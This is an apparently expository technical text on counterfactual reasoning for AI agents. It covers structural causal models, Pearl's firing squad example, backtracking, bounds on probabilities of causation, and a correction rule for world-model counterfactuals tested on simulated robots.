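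The instructors can agree because they share a theory of skiing. It treats the skier as a stick figure with masses and joints, and it gives his progress as a function of the slope and how he moves the joints. The tape supplies the actual slope and motions. Because the theory takes the skier's motions as inputs rather than predicting them, the instructors can change one input, leave the others alone and work out whether he would fall.

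McCarthy calls such a theory approximate. It covers only skiing and does not determine the outcome of some motions. A counterfactual is true or false only relative to the theory. The experience of generations of instructors supports this theory over others, so the counterfactual's truth is not a matter of taste. Where several good theories remain, McCarthy suggests accepting a counterfactual if it is true in all of them.

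McCarthy contrasts this with searching for the closest possible world in which the beginner bent his knees. Perhaps the beginner's knees are stiff from a childhood car accident, which happened because a mosquito annoyed his father while he was driving. Without the accident, the beginner could have bent his knees, but he would also have worried less, eaten more, and fallen because he was too fat. McCarthy sees no way to program a robot to search such worlds, and says ski instructors wouldn't normally consider the mosquito either.

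The agent still has to find the right theory for each query. *The AI Uses of Counterfactuals* (1985) points out that the consequent often shows which theory the speaker has in mind. "What if Otto had come to the party?" could be about the catering or the seating. "If Otto had come, it would have been a bad party" calls for a theory of what makes parties go well. An agent that receives only an antecedent should therefore ask what the answer will be used for before it chooses its coordinates.

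### One equation for each variable

A skier can bend his knees regardless of how he shifts his weight, so those inputs are independent. Most variables in a world model are not independent. For example, the charge in a robot's battery depends on whether the charger was on, and the robot's arrival time depends on the charge. Changing only the charge would leave the old arrival time in place.

A structural causal model deals with this by making the equations independent instead of the values. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026), in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, define it by four components:

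- hidden disturbances U, whose values come from outside the model;
- variables V, whose values the model explains;
- a range of possible values for each variable;
- one equation for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes and the disturbances.

To calculate probabilities, the agent also needs a distribution P(U) over the disturbances. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

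Each equation works in one direction. In "Charge := full if the charger was on", the charger's state determines the charge, but not the reverse. So when the agent models swapping in a flat battery by replacing the equation for the charge, the arrival time changes but the charger's state does not.

Once the model is complete, no further choice of background facts remains. As *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it in its appendix on counterfactuals, a fully specified model directly determines the answer to a counterfactual query. Judea Pearl and his colleagues Alexander Balke and David Galles divide the calculation into three steps:

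1. Abduction: use what was observed to infer the hidden disturbances of the actual case.
2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in the antecedent.
3. Prediction: solve the altered model with the inferred disturbances.

### The firing squad

Pearl's standard example has a court, a captain, two riflemen and a prisoner. If the court orders the execution, the captain gives the signal. Both riflemen shoot if and only if he signals, and the prisoner dies if at least one of them shoots. U stands for the court's order, C for the captain's signal, A and B for the riflemen's shots, and D for the prisoner's death. The slides of Pearl's lecture *Reasoning with Cause and Effect* give the equations as C = U, A = C, B = C and D = A ∨ B, where ∨ means "or".

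Suppose the prisoner is dead and we want to know whether he would still have died if rifleman 1 had not fired. Abduction infers from his death that the court gave the order, because nobody shoots without it. The action step replaces the equation A = C with "A is false". Prediction then runs the remaining equations with the order still given. The captain signals, rifleman 2 shoots, and the prisoner still dies. *Counterfactual Reasoning*, a textbook treatment of the example, notes that this is one reason for using a firing squad, since each shooter can tell himself that the prisoner would have died anyway.

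An agent that omits the action step gets the opposite answer. If it keeps A = C and supposes that rifleman 1 did not fire, it concludes that the captain gave no signal, rifleman 2 did not fire and the prisoner is alive. This inference is right for someone who has heard nothing about the prisoner and learns that rifleman 1 did not fire, but wrong for someone who wants to know what difference rifleman 1's shot made.

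Pearl also considers a nervous rifleman who may fire without an order. Suppose that the probability of an order is 0.6 and that rifleman 1 has a 0.1 chance of being so nervous that he would fire without one, independently of the order. There are four possible combinations of disturbances:

| Order given? | Rifleman 1 nervous? | Probability | What happens | If rifleman 1 had held his fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
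| Yes | Yes | 0.06 | Dead | Dead |
| Yes | No | 0.54 | Dead | Dead |
| No | Yes | 0.04 | Dead | Alive |
| No | No | 0.36 | Alive | Alive |

The prisoner dies in the first three rows, which have a total probability of 0.64. If rifleman 1 had held his fire, the prisoner would have lived in only one of these rows, the one with a nervous rifleman and no order, which has a probability of 0.04. So, given that the prisoner is dead, the chance that this would have saved him is 0.04/0.64 = 0.0625.

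An agent that skipped abduction would use the whole table, find that the prisoner lives whenever there is no order, and answer 0.4. An agent that skipped the action step and treated the supposition as an observation would answer 1, since if rifleman 1 didn't fire, there was no order. Both figures are correct answers to other questions, so neither looks like an error. To catch the mistake, the agent has to check that it used the evidence of the death and that it cut the link between the order and rifleman 1's shot.

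The same table also works for queries about other variables. If the captain had withheld his signal, a prisoner who actually died would have lived unless rifleman 1 was nervous. The probability that he would have lived is therefore 0.54/0.64, or about 0.84. Before the execution, it would have been 0.9. The probability drops because the death is some evidence that the rifleman was nervous.

### When a supposition reaches back to its causes

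In ordinary speech, we can also say that if rifleman 1 had not fired, there would have been no order. Philosophers call this backtracking. *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (Gallow, 2021) says that a counterfactual backtracks if it implies that a difference at one time would have meant a difference at some earlier time.

The usual example comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A man stands on the roof of a tall building with no net below. His friend says that if he jumped, he would die. The man replies that he has no death wish, so if he jumped, there would be a net and he would live. Gallow holds that neither has said anything false. The friend holds fixed that there is no net and lets the man's state of mind vary, while the man does the reverse. An agent that accepted both claims without recording what each speaker held fixed would conclude that if the man jumped,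 he would die and he would not. Vacuous answers contain the same kind of contradiction, but here the supposition is possible.

For planning, the agent needs what Gallow calls causal counterfactuals, which hold fixed everything that the antecedent does not causally influence. An intervention holds these things fixed automatically because it cuts the antecedent off from its causes. The agent can check for accidental backtracking by comparing the antecedent's causes before and after the supposition. If one of them has changed, such as the court's order, the agent has reasoned backwards from the antecedent to its causes.

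Sometimes a user wants the backtracking answer. An engineer who asks what would have been different if the robot had braked may be asking what would have made it brake. The agent should then keep the braking equation and look for different disturbances or earlier events that lead to braking. It also has to decide how far back these may differ from what actually happened. Khoo, in *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited*, makes this choice explicit by letting counterfactuals range over a restricted set of ways history could have gone from a past time that the context supplies.

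Even causal counterfactuals run into a problem if the laws of nature are deterministic. Given the laws and the initial conditions of the universe, only one choice could have occurred, so if the agent had chosen otherwise, either a law would have been violated or the initial conditions would have been different. Gallow uses a pair of bets to show that it matters which of these an agent accepts. Bet *a* pays $10 if no law of nature is ever violated and nothing otherwise. Bet *b* pays $1 if no law is violated and $11 otherwise. An agent that is certain of the laws should take *a*. But if it believes that choosing differently would have required a violation, it will think *b* is a dollar better whichever bet it expects to take. If it expects to take *a*, it thinks that *a* pays $10 and that *b* would have paid $11. If it expects to take *b*, it thinks that *b* pays $1 and that *a* would have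 paid nothing. An agent that lets the initial conditions vary instead will prefer the worse option in a similar bet on those conditions.

Gallow keeps both the laws and the initial conditions independent of the choice. This requires rejecting a logical principle that most theories accept, that if two things would each have been so, then whatever they jointly imply would have been so too. A structural causal model of a robot and a corridor avoids the puzzle without solving it. The intervention breaks the equation for the robot's choice, but the model has no variable for whether its equations hold, so it can't represent a bet on whether they do.

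### Why the model gives one answer

An acyclic structural causal model, in which no variable causes itself directly or through others, can't prove both C and not-C, although a set of beliefs can. In an acyclic model, the agent can list the variables so that each comes after all its causes. Given the disturbances, the first variable's equation yields exactly one value, and so does each later equation, because it uses only values already computed. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant. This can remove a dependence but never adds one, so the same order still works and the altered model also has exactly one solution.

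If the equations in a model form a cycle, they can have no solution or more than one. Suppose a heater is on if and only if the room is cold, and the room is warm if and only if the heater is on. No combination of values satisfies both equations, so if "would" means "in every solution", every claim about what would happen is vacuously true. Now suppose each of two robots at a doorway goes through if and only if the other waits. There are two solutions, and the equations don't determine which robot goes. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) therefore treats the logic of models with unique solutions separately from that of causal models in general. An agent can often remove a cycle by giving each variable a time, so that the heater's state now affects the temperature a minute later, and that temperature affects the heater a minute after that.

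Two rules follow from this way of computing answers, and an agent can use them as checks:

- **Effectiveness.** If the agent sets X to x, then X is x in the result. If it supposes that rifleman 1 held his fire, he must not fire in the altered case.
- **Composition.** If W would have had the value w anyway, then setting W to w as well changes nothing else. Without rifleman 1's shot, rifleman 2 would still have fired. Forcing him to fire as well must leave the prisoner just as dead.

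A third rule, reversibility, rules out the multiple solutions that feedback loops can produce. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) notes that reversibility follows from composition in acyclic models. It credits Galles and Pearl with proving that the three rules hold in all causal models, and Joseph Halpern with proving that no further rules are needed. According to *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017), Galles and Pearl's complete system covers only models in which each variable has finitely many values.

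In a model with explicit equations, these rules can fail only through a programming error. *CausalProfiler* (2025), which generates artificial test cases, uses them to check randomly sampled models for such errors. Testing the rules is more informative for a neural network that has learned to produce counterfactuals without explicit equations. As a special case of composition, imposing the action that actually occurred must reproduce the actual record. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) also suggests comparing the results of several interventions made one after another with the results of making them all at once.

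Passing the checks doesn't prove much. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an image model which always returns the original picture gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility, although it is useless. It fails only the effectiveness check. A false model can pass all three. If the agent wrongly believes that rifleman 2 has blanks and replaces D = A ∨ B with D = A, its answers will still pass every check, and it will conclude that rifleman 1 could have saved the prisoner. The checks only test whether the answers are consistent with each other, so the agent needs evidence about the rifles to tell whether its equations are right.

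### Mechanisms or propositions

*Useful Counterfactuals* (Costello and McCarthy, 1999) developed the cartesian account further and argued that such counterfactuals let an agent learn from experiences it did not quite have. Pearl's critique appeared in the paper's open review in Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence, where Costello and McCarthy replied.

Pearl accepts that every account of counterfactuals has to keep other things equal, but he sees an open question about which things. His answer is mechanisms, meaning the equations, rather than propositions or the values of variables. In the firing squad example, suppose the captain had not signalled. An agent that keeps the mechanism "riflemen fire when the captain signals" concludes that the prisoner would be alive, whereas one that keeps the proposition "both riflemen fired" concludes that he would still be dead.

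Pearl admits that this commitment demands a lot of the agent. It has to mark certain sentences as mechanisms, represent them differently from facts and observations, and have exactly one mechanism for each variable. An ordinary rule is not enough. Suppose an agent knows only "if the alarm sounds, the robot stops", and both have happened. The rule doesn't determine whether the robot would have stopped without the alarm. To answer that, the agent must extend the rule to a function that also specifies what the robot does when the alarm is silent.

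Costello and McCarthy reply that the technical differences are small and that they are mainly concerned with common-sense theories written in logic. They had proved that a counterfactual is true in a causal model exactly when it is true in a corresponding cartesian frame, where the mechanisms serve as the coordinates. Pearl calls this result correct but tangential. Costello and McCarthy concede that it does not address where cartesian frames or causal mechanisms come from. The most important limit of both approaches is that neither gives the agent a way to obtain them. Both approaches replace the circular question of which facts are cotenable with a question about how the world works, which the agent can at least investigate.

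The two sides disagree more sharply about which counterfactuals deserve attention. Pearl considers all true ones useful because, like scientific laws, they express what stays constant when other things change. For instance, we can use Ohm's law to work out what the voltage would have been with a different current. Costello and McCarthy call a counterfactual useful only if believing it can affect behaviour. Their example is a driver who overtakes near the top of a hill without an accident. If he believes that he would have hit an oncoming car head-on had there been one, he learns the non-counterfactual fact that overtaking there is unsafe. They see no such lesson in the firing squad example, and they doubt that anyone could learn anything from the claim that Caesar would have used catapults in Korea.

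McCarthy had objected to that example before. In his 1985 note he insists that a theory is flawed if it treats the atom-bomb sentence and the catapult sentence as equals. The bomb sentence could serve a real argument about whether modern scruples prevent military victory, with Caesar as a commander who lacks them. He regards the catapult sentence as a joke that depends on the bomb sentence. He thinks the purpose of the query should rule out the catapult sentence before context is considered.

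Usefulness in this sense is a good rule for choosing which queries an agent should spend time on, but it does not determine their answers. The firing squad example is also more useful than its critics claim. It has the same structure as asking whether a self-driving car with a backup brake would have stopped if its main controller had not braked, and the answer to that question shows whether the backup works.

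In a second round of comments, Graham White raised a problem about time. The state of a mechanical system, such as the planets, consists of the positions and velocities of its parts. Suppose we describe these states by coordinates, one of which is time. Changing the time alone should move the system along its actual path, so the other coordinates must stay constant along each path and distinguish that path from all the others. Physicists call quantities that stay constant along a path integrals of the motion, and most systems have too few of them. For three bodies moving under gravity, fixing the momentum, angular momentum and energy still leaves a seven-dimensional space of possibilities. So the cartesian account seems unable to give a meaning even to "if the ball is here now, it will be there in a second".

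Costello and McCarthy answer that we can use the initial positions and velocities as coordinates, together with the time elapsed. This works, and a world model does the same when it starts from a state and steps forward. But all the predictions then come from the equations of motion, and Costello and McCarthy admit that their theory adds little. White also asks whether an agent may change its vocabulary to make a problem easier, and they answer only "Yes". That answer needs a qualification, because describing a box by its left end and length, instead of by its two ends, changed what would happen if the left end moved. The agent may change its coordinates, but it has to translate the old instructions about what stays fixed into the new vocabulary.

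### Definitions and disjunctions

A structural causal model guarantees a unique answer even if the supposition makes no sense. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a system that its operators can pause during an attack if at least k of n designated signers approve. The variable Q, for quorum, is 1 if at least k signers have approved. The system pauses if there is an attack and Q is 1, and a loss occurs if it does not pause. According to the equations, do(Q = 1) prevents the loss even if nobody has approved.

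But a quorum is by definition a sufficient number of approvals, so an intervention that sets a quorum with no approvals describes an impossible state, like a total of 10 whose two parts are 2 and 3. An agent reasoning from a list of beliefs that included the definition could notice the contradiction. In a causal model, the intervention deletes the definition along with the equation, and the model returns an answer with no warning. To prevent this, a designer can treat defined quantities as McCarthy treats the distance from the origin, letting the agent compute them but never set them. Chakraborty and colleagues also mention causal models with constraints, which exclude impossible states.

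Definitions of this kind are easy to miss when they connect two descriptions of one event. White borrows a case from the philosophers J. L. Austin and Donald Davidson, in which a man admits to pulling a trigger but pleads that he did not know the gun was loaded. On this view, his pulling the trigger and his shooting the victim are the same event. An agent that stores them as separate variables can suppose that one did not happen and the other did. Costello and McCarthy replied that they had not examined conditions of identity.

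Disjunctive suppositions are also a problem because they don't specify which equations to replace. For example, "if rifleman 1 or rifleman 2 had held his fire" doesn't settle whether the prisoner would be dead. He would be if only one of them had held his fire, but not if both had. Many suppositions that look simple leave a similar choice open. "If the robot had not driven at two metres per second" covers every other speed, including zero. Pearl's criticism of Costello and McCarthy applies here too. An antecedent is a proposition, and something has to determine which mechanisms to alter before the agent can treat it as an action. A cautious agent can work out the result of each way of making the antecedent true and give a single answer only if the results all agree. Otherwise it should report the different results or ask which alternative the user means.

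### Interventions nobody could carry out

Some suppositions make sense and name only one variable, yet still lead to useless advice. Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of an automated system that shows an alarm, which a human operator can answer by aborting. The operator aborts (H) if the alarm appears (A) and there is enough time to respond (T), so H := A ∧ T, where ∧ means "and". A bad outcome occurs if the operator does not abort. In the actual case, the alarm appeared but there was not enough time. The intervention do(H = 1) prevents the bad outcome, which suggests that the operator could have prevented it. But the intervention overrides the equation that makes aborting depend on having enough time.

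They call this the intervention–feasibility gap. It also affects advice to people an algorithm has turned down. A change in someone's recorded features may reverse the decision even when that person cannot make the change.

Their remedy leaves the causal model unchanged and restricts which interventions count as alternatives for a given agent. Each agent controls certain variables. Each of its actions uses resources, such as time or money, and has a gate, a condition that opens or closes depending on the situation and on what the agent can observe. An agent could have brought about an outcome only if some sequence of its actions would have led to it, with each action's gate open and enough resources available at its turn. The sequence may set each variable at most once.

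In the pause switch example, each signer controls only his own approval, and the gate is open as long as he can see that the voting period is still running. If k is greater than 1, no single signer could have prevented the loss, but any k signers with sufficient resources could have prevented it together. If the voting period had ended, nobody could have prevented it. The intervention do(Q = 1) is excluded because no signer controls Q, so the restriction also rules out a quorum without approvals in this case.

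Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if all of an agent's actions are free and open, the restricted account gives the same results as ordinary interventions on the variables the agent controls. Adding members to a group never reduces what the group can do. Extra resources never reduce what an agent can do either, as long as they never close a gate. Finding a suitable sequence within a given number of steps is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases, although a proposed sequence is easy to check. The hardness proof uses an agent that can freely set n switches and wants to make a logical formula true, which is a standard hard problem.

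An agent should apply the restriction to queries about what someone could have done, and drop it when looking for the cause of a failure. An operator's share of the blame, for example, depends on what the operator could have done. But the alarm's designers need the unrestricted answer about T, because it shows that an earlier warning would have helped, even though nobody in the control room could have changed T.

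The restriction is also weaker than it appears, because it requires that a successful sequence of actions existed, but not that the agent could have known which one it was. Suppose a robot stands at a locked door with a keypad and does not know the code. The robot controls what it types and has the resources to type the right digits, so under this restriction it could have opened the door, unless a designer adds a requirement that the robot know the code.

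## Reconstructing what another action would have done in the same case

A structural causal model gives one answer to a counterfactual query because its designer has specified how every hidden disturbance enters the equations. An agent that learns its world model from experience has no such equations, only records of past cases that each show the outcome of one action.

To plan ahead, an agent needs to know only how well each action does on average, which it can learn by trying different actions in different cases. Its choice doesn't depend on whether two actions succeed in the same cases or in different ones.

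To find out whether a failure came from a bad choice or bad luck, an agent has to work out what another action would have done under the same hidden disturbance. Its records don't contain that outcome.

### Anything from 50% to 100%

Suppose a robot can pick up parts with grip a or grip a′. It has tried both on many parts, choosing between them at random, and a worked 40% of the time while a′ worked 70% of the time. Now it has used a and dropped the part. Would a′ have worked on that part?

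The answer about an intervention is 70%, whatever happened with grip a. The counterfactual answer depends on how many of the parts that fail with a would succeed with a′. Out of 100 typical parts, grip a would succeed with 40 and fail with 60, and grip a′ would succeed with 70. The trials don't show how far these groups overlap, because the robot never used both grips on the same part under the same conditions.

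- For the lowest possible answer, assume that a′ works with all 40 parts that a can lift. The other 30 successes of a′ must then be among the 60 parts that a drops, and 30/60 is 50%.
- For the highest, assume that a′ works with all 60 parts that a drops. Its other 10 successes are among the parts that a can lift, and 60/60 is 100%.

Let q be the probability that both grips would succeed. The probability that a fails and a′ succeeds is then 0.7 − q, and the counterfactual chance is (0.7 − q)/0.6. Since q must be between 0.4 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.1 and 0.4, the chance lies between 0.5 and 1.

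Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, use the term "probability of sufficiency" for the probability that a cause would have produced an effect in a case where both were absent. They find its bounds by searching all the joint distributions that fit the data. The bounds are therefore sharp, meaning that narrowing them requires more data or stronger assumptions.

A robot that answers "70%" doesn't contradict its data, because 70% lies within the interval. But it is assuming that dropping the part with one grip gives no information about whether the other grip would have worked, which is unlikely if the part was greasy. A robot that gives the same answer after a success as after a failure has not used the evidence from the actual case.

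### What narrows the interval

Monotonicity is one assumption that fixes the answer. Here it means that a′ never fails where a would have worked. Then q is 0.4 and the answer is exactly 50%. This assumption favours a′ but gives the lowest figure, because 40 of the 70 successes of a′ are then with parts that a could have lifted anyway, which leaves only 30 with parts that a could not lift.

The robot can also combine its random trials with records of someone who chose the grip deliberately. Suppose a human operator who can see the grease handles 100 similar parts:

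| Grip the operator chose | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 35 |
| a′ | 40 | 20 |

According to the random trials, a′ would have succeeded with 70 of these 100 parts. It succeeded with 40 of the parts for which she chose it, so it would also have succeeded with 30 of the 40 for which she chose a. At most 5 of those 30 are parts that a lifted. So a′ would have succeeded with between 25 and 30 of the 35 parts she dropped using a, which is 71% to 86%. The answer of 70% is outside this interval. As Tian and Pearl point out, trials and observations together give information that neither gives alone. The calculation is valid only if the operator's parts are like those in the trials.

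Measuring more about each case can also narrow the bounds, as *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows. Suppose half the parts are heavy. Grip a always drops heavy parts, while grip a′ lifts 90% of them. With light parts, grip a succeeds 80% of the time and grip a′ 50%. The overall success rates are still 40% and 70%, but the interval for the share of grip a's failures in which grip a′ would have succeeded shrinks to between 75% and 92%.

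For a single failure, the effect of knowing the weight depends on the part. If the robot dropped a heavy part, the answer is exactly 90%, because the robot always drops heavy parts with action a, so the failure adds no information. If it dropped a light part, the answer could be anything from 0 to 100%. This interval is wider than the original one, and a robot that reported only the overall interval would hide that difference.

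Incomplete knowledge of causes can also help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses it to exclude some of the joint distributions that would otherwise fit the data. Most early results concern two actions and two outcomes, but a robot may have many actions and several degrees of success. Shu and Li prove in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) that a single formula gives sharp bounds for any finite number of actions and outcomes.

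### Why better predictions don't settle it

The gap can be just as wide with continuous outcomes. In the earlier example, where the other action gives either U or 1 − U, an agent that has observed 0.9 can't tell whether the other action would have given 0.9 or 0.1. Without further information, it can minimize its largest possible error by answering 0.5, which is what it would have said before observing anything.

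*Counterfactual World Models* proves that perfect predictions don't guarantee that a generative model correctly reconstructs what another action would have done in the same case. Such a model turns random noise into an outcome, so one can try to work out which noise produced the observed outcome and reuse it with another action. But training doesn't determine which outcome a particular noise value produces under each action. If we replace the noise value u with 1 − u only when the action is a′, the model still generates every outcome as often as before and gets the same score on any test of its predictions, but its counterfactuals are reversed.

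So this fault never appears as a prediction error. It can be detected only by building a second model that fits the data equally well but links the actions differently, and comparing the two models' answers. To find out which answer is right, the agent needs to try both actions under the same disturbance. This is easy in a simulator, and a real robot can do it if the disturbance lasts long enough, as the error from a badly calibrated motor does.

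Otherwise the agent needs an assumption, such as rank preservation, which applies if a larger disturbance always produces a larger outcome, whatever the action. A case in the top tenth of outcomes for one action would then also be in the top tenth for any other, so the agent that observed 0.9 should answer 0.9. Gumbel-max models make a different assumption for outcomes that fall into categories.

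### Adding the surprise to the prediction

*Counterfactual World Models* proposes a simple rule for physical systems. Let s be the state before the action, a the action taken, s′ the observed outcome, and μ(s, a) the average outcome that the world model predicts. The estimate for another action a′ is

s′ + μ(s, a′) − μ(s, a).

The agent can estimate what another action would have done by taking the actual outcome, adding its world model's prediction for the other action, and subtracting the model's prediction for the action it took. Suppose an agent steers a boat north in an unknown current. Its model predicts that the boat will end up 10 metres north, but the boat ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres east. If the model predicts 10 metres east for an easterly heading, the estimate is 13 metres east. The agent doesn't need a model of the current, because the 3-metre drift already shows the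 current's effect.

This works if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. The rate at which the state changes is then v(s, a) + b(s, ε), where v is the effect of the action and b is the effect of the disturbance ε. After a short time h, the state is

s + h·v(s, a) + h·b(s, ε) + terms of order h².

If we write the same expression for a′ and subtract, the term h·b(s, ε) cancels. To first order, the effect of changing the action therefore doesn't depend on the disturbance, and the difference between the model's two predictions estimates that effect.

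The remaining error is of order h², while the disturbance moves the outcome by an amount of order h. The ratio of the squared error to the variance caused by the disturbance is therefore also of order h², so halving a short time step cuts this ratio to about a quarter. No other method with the same information can improve on this rate in every such system. If the two effects simply add, the rule is exact, and no other rule is exact in all systems of that kind.

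In the boat example, the error arises because different headings take the boat to places where the current differs. In tests with headings that led to points about one boat length apart, the unavoidable error was 8% of what it would have been without the observed outcome when eddies were five boat lengths across, and 49% when they were 1.25 boat lengths across. How fast the current changed over time hardly mattered, since the boat would have met the same changes on any heading.

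Whether a given time step is short enough depends on the system, and ordinary records aren't enough to determine it. Justifying the assumption of separate forces also requires knowledge of the machine, because two systems can produce the same records even when the assumption holds in only one of them.

### Tests on simulated machines

The main experiments used five simulators, including a robot hand, a robot arm, a moving glass of water and an underwater vehicle. Each had hidden disturbances, such as an error in a motor's target position. For each simulator, the researchers trained a predictor on about 8,000 short episodes, which it received only as images. To score the counterfactuals, they restarted the simulator from the same state with the same disturbance and ran three other actions. They didn't use these runs for training or for choosing between models.

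The score is how much of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes the estimates explain. A score of 100% is perfect, and 0% is no better than always predicting the average. On four of the simulators, the predictors scored 38–46% without the correction and 86–96% with it. A predictor that had the true simulator but not the observed outcome scored about 50%.

Two controls indicate that the gain comes from evidence about the actual disturbance. Repeating the observed outcome as the answer for every other action scored at most 44%. Correcting with an outcome from a different disturbance scored between −15% and 6%.

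The underwater vehicle was harder, with the corrected estimates scoring 71–74% on the same amount of data and needing sixteen times as much to reach 90–94%. The predictor had not learned the effects of the commands well enough, and the correction adds any error in the difference between its two predictions to the estimate.

These results are strong evidence that the rule works where its assumptions hold, but the size of the gain depends partly on how the experiments were designed. The researchers made the disturbances large enough to cause about half the variation in outcomes, and smaller disturbances would reduce the possible gain. The best scores also relied on an extra network, trained with labels, that extracts physical quantities such as joint angles from the images. When the researchers applied the correction to the image features instead, the scores on the same four simulators were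 73–94%. All the tests were in simulation, and each reconstructed only a single action.

### Choosing in hindsight

In hindsight planning, an agent uses the rule to search for an action that would have worked. In a test of this, the planner saw one action and its outcome, then received a goal that some other action would have reached from the same state under the same disturbance. It chose a command, and the simulator replayed the event with that command.

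In this test, the planner with the correction succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but not the observed outcome. The same predictor without the correction succeeded in 9–25%, and a planner that knew both the simulator and the disturbance always succeeded. The comparison is slightly unfair to the planner that had only the true simulator, because it minimized the expected distance to the goal, which isn't always the best way to land within a fixed distance of it. Two further attempts at the same event raised the corrected planner's success rate to 51–97%.

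Finding the right action in hindsight helps with the next action only if the disturbance is still there. When one fault lasted for a whole episode of three actions, the correction raised the success rate from 4–25% to 11–51%. When each action met a new disturbance, the correction changed the success rate by between −4 and +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, it lowered the success rate by 4–15 points, because the planner treated its own prediction errors as disturbances.

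An agent should therefore ask whether the cause of a failure is likely to persist. If a gust of wind knocked the part from the gripper, the agent should plan its next attempt using an ordinary prediction that averages over possible gusts. But if the gripper is bent, an action that would have worked last time will probably work now.

### Where the correction makes things worse

Even when the average predictions are perfect, the correction can increase the error. *Counterfactual World Models* measures this by dividing the squared error of the corrected estimate by the squared error of the best prediction that ignores the outcome. The correction helps if this ratio is below 1. For errors in a motor's target position, the ratio was at most 0.033 in the coordinates that the motors controlled directly.

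The correction roughly doubled the prediction error when the disturbance scaled the command instead of adding to it. Suppose a worn motor usually delivers 90% of the movement that the robot commands, but this time delivers only 50%. The robot commands 10 centimetres to the right and moves 5. If it had commanded 10 centimetres to the left, it would have moved 5 centimetres left. The model's ordinary prediction is 9 centimetres left. The correction rule predicts 13, because it treats the 4 centimetres of movement missing from the first case as a push to the left. On the robot hand, a fault of this kind reduced the corrected score from about 86% to about −12%, while the uncorrected predictor still scored about 41%.

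An agent can sometimes notice this fault in its records, because outcomes vary more after large commands than after small ones. But an equal spread doesn't prove that the correction is safe. In the mechanism where one action gives U and the other gives 1 − U, both actions have the same spread of outcomes, yet the ratio is 4.

Contacts make reconstruction difficult because a small change in a push can determine whether the pusher touches the block. In a pushing task, the ratio for the block's velocity was between 1.5 and 1.9. If the pusher just missed the block, the observed outcome gives no information about how the block would have moved after a hit. It is a warning sign if only one of the two actions leads to contact, or if a slightly different disturbance would have changed whether contact occurred.

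The rule can also fail because of the quantity the agent uses to describe the outcome. For the underwater vehicle's pitch (how far its nose points up or down), the ratio was 0 with the sine of the angle and 1.67 with the cosine. The cosine is the same for 10 degrees up and 10 degrees down. Suppose the vehicle's command should tilt it 10 degrees up, but a disturbance adds another 10. Under the opposite command, the same disturbance would have left it level. If disturbances are equally likely in either direction, the model predicts the same average cosine for both commands, so the rule repeats the observed cosine of 20 degrees instead of giving the cosine of 0 degrees. The rule can even give cosines above 1, which are impossible and so a clear sign of the fault.

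Raw pixels have a similar problem. Adding the difference between two average images to a picture of the boat leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy instead of moving the boat. The agent should extract positions and angles, then apply the correction to those.

### Replays in which something else has changed

Many world models produce a complete replay instead of correcting an observed outcome. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that two replays may both look plausible even when something that should have stayed the same, such as the mass of a grasped object, differs between them. Without a reliable estimate of the hidden factors in the actual case, the model only generates a typical scene for the other action.

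In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to how models store the state of the world. A model that mixes many factors together in its internal state may still predict well, but changing the action may then alter parts of the state that the action could not have affected. They recommend models that separate what an agent's actions influence from the rest of the environment.

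To detect the fault, the agent can compare the two replays on everything the action can't influence, such as the lighting or a car that hasn't yet had time to react. The driving models that left out the car from the side street would have failed this test. A factor such as mass doesn't appear in the picture, so the agent needs to look for its effects. For instance, it could end both replays with the same lift and check whether the model predicts the same load on the motor.

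### Actions that the records don't cover

The correction depends on how well the model predicts the effect of changing the action, and the agent has to learn that effect from its records. If an autopilot never turns hard, its logs contain no evidence about hard turns. Zidan and colleagues note that a world model may still produce a replay of such an action that is coherent but wrong about cause and effect, which they call counterfactual hallucination. The risk grows as the action gets further from those in the records.

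A common way to detect extrapolation is to train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. Strong disagreement suggests that they are extrapolating. Some planners subtract a penalty from an action's predicted reward in proportion to this disagreement, and others end an imagined course of action when it leaves the range of the data. The penalty is useful when an agent is choosing what to do next, because it steers the agent away from actions it knows little about. But it is a poor way to judge a past choice, because it would make unfamiliar alternatives look worse than they are, and the agent would too often conclude that it had chosen well. When judging a past choice, the agent should instead report that the query lies outside its data.

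Records can also mislead about actions they do cover. Suppose a skipper feels the current and steers against it, but the logs contain only images and rudder positions. Hard left turns then appear mostly in currents that push the boat to the right, and a model trained on the logs learns that turning left has little effect. More logs from the same skipper won't correct this, and several models trained on them will all make the same mistake. Someone can detect it by trying rudder positions at random and comparing the average results with those in the logs.

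Agreement between models is also weak evidence because models built in the same way can give the same answer to a question that the data leave open. Models trained on the random grip trials would all estimate that a succeeds 40% of the time and a′ 70%. Those built in the same way might also agree on whether a′ would have lifted the part that the robot dropped, although the trials are consistent with any probability from 50% to 100%.

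## Replaying whole courses of action, including those of language-model agents

The correction rule in the previous section reconstructs one action at a time. But whether a patient recovers or a robot reaches its goal usually depends on a series of actions, and changing an early action changes the situations the agent faces later. The agent therefore has to replay the whole series to judge it.

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the system is in one of a set of states, and the agent chooses an action and receives a reward. The system then moves to a state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state s and the action a. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and a path is the record of states and actions in one run.

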